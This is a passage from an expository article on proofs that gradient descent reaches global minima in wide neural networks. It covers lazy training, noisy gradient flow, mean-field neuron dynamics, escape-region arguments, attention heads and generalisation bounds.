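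The proof could not rely on convexity here, even near a minimum. The minimisers of a convex function form a convex set, but the minimisers of this loss lie on the curve ab = 1, and points strictly between two nearby minimisers on the line segment joining them have positive loss.

The condition requires at least as many weights as examples. With M weights and n examples, H has rank at most M, so its smallest eigenvalue is zero whenever M < n. For M ≥ n, *Fit without fear* (2021) estimates, by counting parameters, that H is singular on a set of dimension n − 1. For ½(ab − 1)², where n = 1, this gives dimension 0, which matches the fact that H is singular only at the origin.

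### Learning features

The main objection to near-linear training, often called *lazy training*, is that it barely changes the hidden neurons, so the network behaves almost like a linear model with fixed random features. Razborov finds this criticism partly justified but replies that evidence of convergence outside this regime is fragmentary or empirical, and that tools for harder cases are best developed on simple ones.

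*Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues, 2026) proves convergence for networks of any fixed depth without requiring the weights to stay near their initial values. It uses smooth activations and adds Gaussian noise of strength 1/β and a matching weight penalty to gradient flow. The main inequality bounds the average of any non-negative quantity during training in terms of its values at initialisation. A badly conditioned tangent kernel is exponentially unlikely at initialisation, so the inequality implies that it remains unlikely later, even after the weights have moved far.

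The noise prevents the loss from reaching zero. For two-layer networks with standard scaling, the expected loss falls exponentially to a level of order n/β. Weaker noise lowers this level but also weakens the inequality, so the width must exceed order βn, up to logarithms. Any fixed target loss then requires a width of about n², or n³ for deeper networks. Tsipory and colleagues put the best earlier requirements for noiseless training at n^(5/3) and n² respectively, so their result allows more movement during training but needs somewhat wider networks. In their experiments with a two-layer network, the gradients of the outputs turned substantially away from their initial direction. For two-layer networks, they also prove that switching the noise off after a set time can bring the loss to zero with probability close to 1.

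### Training as a flow of neurons

Changing the scale of the output makes the neurons move further. With a factor of 1/m instead of 1/√m, the neurons must move by a distance that does not shrink with m to change the output noticeably. The network's output is then an average over neurons, and one can describe the network by the distribution ρ of its neurons (a, w), where a is the output weight and w the vector of input weights:

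f(x) = ∫ a max(0, w·x) dρ(a, w).

The network's output is linear in ρ, so the squared loss is convex in ρ. However, gradient flow can still get stuck, because it moves existing neurons continuously and cannot remove a neuron in one place and create one elsewhere.

For half the expected squared error, define

g(w) = E[(f(x) − y) max(0, w·x)].

Adding a small amount of a new neuron (a, w) changes the loss in proportion to a·g(w). The distribution is optimal if g is zero everywhere, because then no new neuron can help. It is only stationary if the existing neurons feel no force. In the flow, each neuron moves according to

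da/dt = −g(w), dw/dt = −a∇g(w).

For the data point x = 1, y = 1 from the first section, a distribution in which every neuron has w < 0 is stationary and outputs zero. But g(w) = −max(0, w), so a neuron with positive a and w would lower the loss. If even a small fraction of the neurons start with positive a and w, they grow until the network fits the label.

### Why a non-optimal limit is unstable

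*On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models* (Chizat and Bach, 2018) turns this observation into a general argument. Suppose the flow converges to a distribution that is not optimal. Then g(w) is nonzero for some w, and choosing a with the opposite sign gives a neuron with a·g(w) < 0.

For ReLU, doubling w doubles g(w), which gives

d(a² + ‖w‖²)/dt = −4a·g(w).

Neurons in the region where a·g(w) is negative therefore grow. Their directions also move to make a·g(w) more negative relative to their size, so they stay in the region. For a suitable η > 0, every neuron whose direction on the unit sphere has a·g(w) below −η grows exponentially. This remains true when the distribution is only close to its limit, because the forces then differ only slightly. The neurons therefore grow without bound, which contradicts convergence.

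The contradiction requires some neurons to be in that region at late times, so the initial distribution must cover all directions, for example by filling a sphere around the origin. The flow deforms the distribution continuously, so every direction remains covered at every finite time. The argument does not require second derivatives at the limit and applies in the same way to every non-optimal limit.

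The ReLU calculation is only formal, because the kinks prevent the flow from being well defined. Chizat and Bach obtain a rigorous theorem by replacing each input weight wᵢ with wᵢ|wᵢ| and fixing the output signs, which keeps the same set of functions but makes the neurons' outputs differentiable in the weights. They also assume that the level −η exists and that the flow converges. They consider failure to converge unexpected but could not rule it out, and they cite the circling flow of Absil and colleagues as a counterexample to convergence in general.

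### Attention heads and other activations

Petit, Poon and Peyré (2026), in *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models*, extend the argument to activations that lack the exact scaling of ReLU. Their central notion is an *escape region*, a set of neurons that contains an open set and in which a·g(w) stays below some −η for as long as the distribution remains near the supposed limit. Each neuron that starts there satisfies

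d(a²/2)/dt = −a·g(w) ≥ η,

so the average of a² over all neurons grows without bound. But if the distribution converges in the *Wasserstein distance* (the smallest root-mean-square distance the neurons must move to turn one distribution into another), this average stays bounded. An initial distribution that puts some probability in every open set always leaves some neurons in the escape region, so the limit must be a global minimum.

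The remaining task is to find an escape region for each kind of activation. For networks with a single output and bounded activations such as tanh, Petit and colleagues add an assumption to repair a step in the 2018 proof, because the forces on neurons with very large input weights can vanish. For GELU and SiLU, smooth activations that resemble ReLU at large scales, they place the region at large weights and require the inputs to have a density, which excludes finite datasets. A third construction allows finite datasets and several outputs, but assumes that ‖g‖² has a local maximum with an invertible Hessian whenever the distribution is not optimal.

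The third construction also covers a layer of attention heads, the components of a transformer that combine information from different positions in a text. Each head computes a weighted average of the input vectors, with weights that depend on a matrix A, and multiplies the result by a matrix V. The output is linear in V, so V takes the place of a, and the number of heads replaces the number of neurons. The theorem covers only a single layer in which A is trained directly, whereas in transformers A is normally the product of two trained matrices. The theorem also still assumes that the flow converges.

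### Rates and finite widths

These infinite-width theorems don't give the training time or the number of neurons required. Petit and colleagues prove that, for any ε > 0, all sufficiently wide networks end within ε of the lowest loss, but they give no formula for how wide that is. Chizat and Bach trained student networks to match a four-neuron ReLU teacher. Training failed with 5 neurons and succeeded with 10 and with 100, so the limit may describe quite small networks.

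Petit and colleagues cite two quantitative results in special cases. Chen and colleagues proved that wide networks with the 1/m scaling converge at a linear rate when the output weights are fixed and the inputs are linearly independent, which requires n ≤ d. Glasgow and colleagues bounded the difference between finite-width and infinite-width networks over training times that grow polynomially, for labels that depend on a single direction of the input. Tsipory and colleagues say that this approach mostly covers networks with two or three layers.

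### New data

Fitting the training set does not guarantee good predictions on new data. The theorem of Du and colleagues holds for any bounded labels, including random ones, and their experiments fitted 1,000 random labels. No network can predict new random labels, so the theorem cannot guarantee good predictions.

Tsipory and colleagues use this fact to show that their method needs β to be at least of order n. An earlier result by Harel and colleagues implies that, if the noise were stronger, the errors on training data and new data would be nearly equal. The training error on random labels would then stay high, so no convergence theorem could hold for arbitrary labels.

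Guarantees for new data therefore need assumptions about the labels. The error bound for new data in *Fine-Grained Analysis* depends on the same matrix H∞ as the training speed. In the linear approximation, starting from zero output, fitting labels y moves the weights by a squared distance of yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y. For two inputs 10° apart, this squared distance is about 2 if the labels are equal and 57 if they are opposite. Labels that vary smoothly with the input need less movement and give better bounds.

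*Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proves that, for sufficiently regular targets, gradient descent on a deep ReLU network of polynomial width matches the best error rates of kernel methods, which fit a linear model on fixed features. This answers the objection for near-linear training but does not show that such networks outperform kernel methods.
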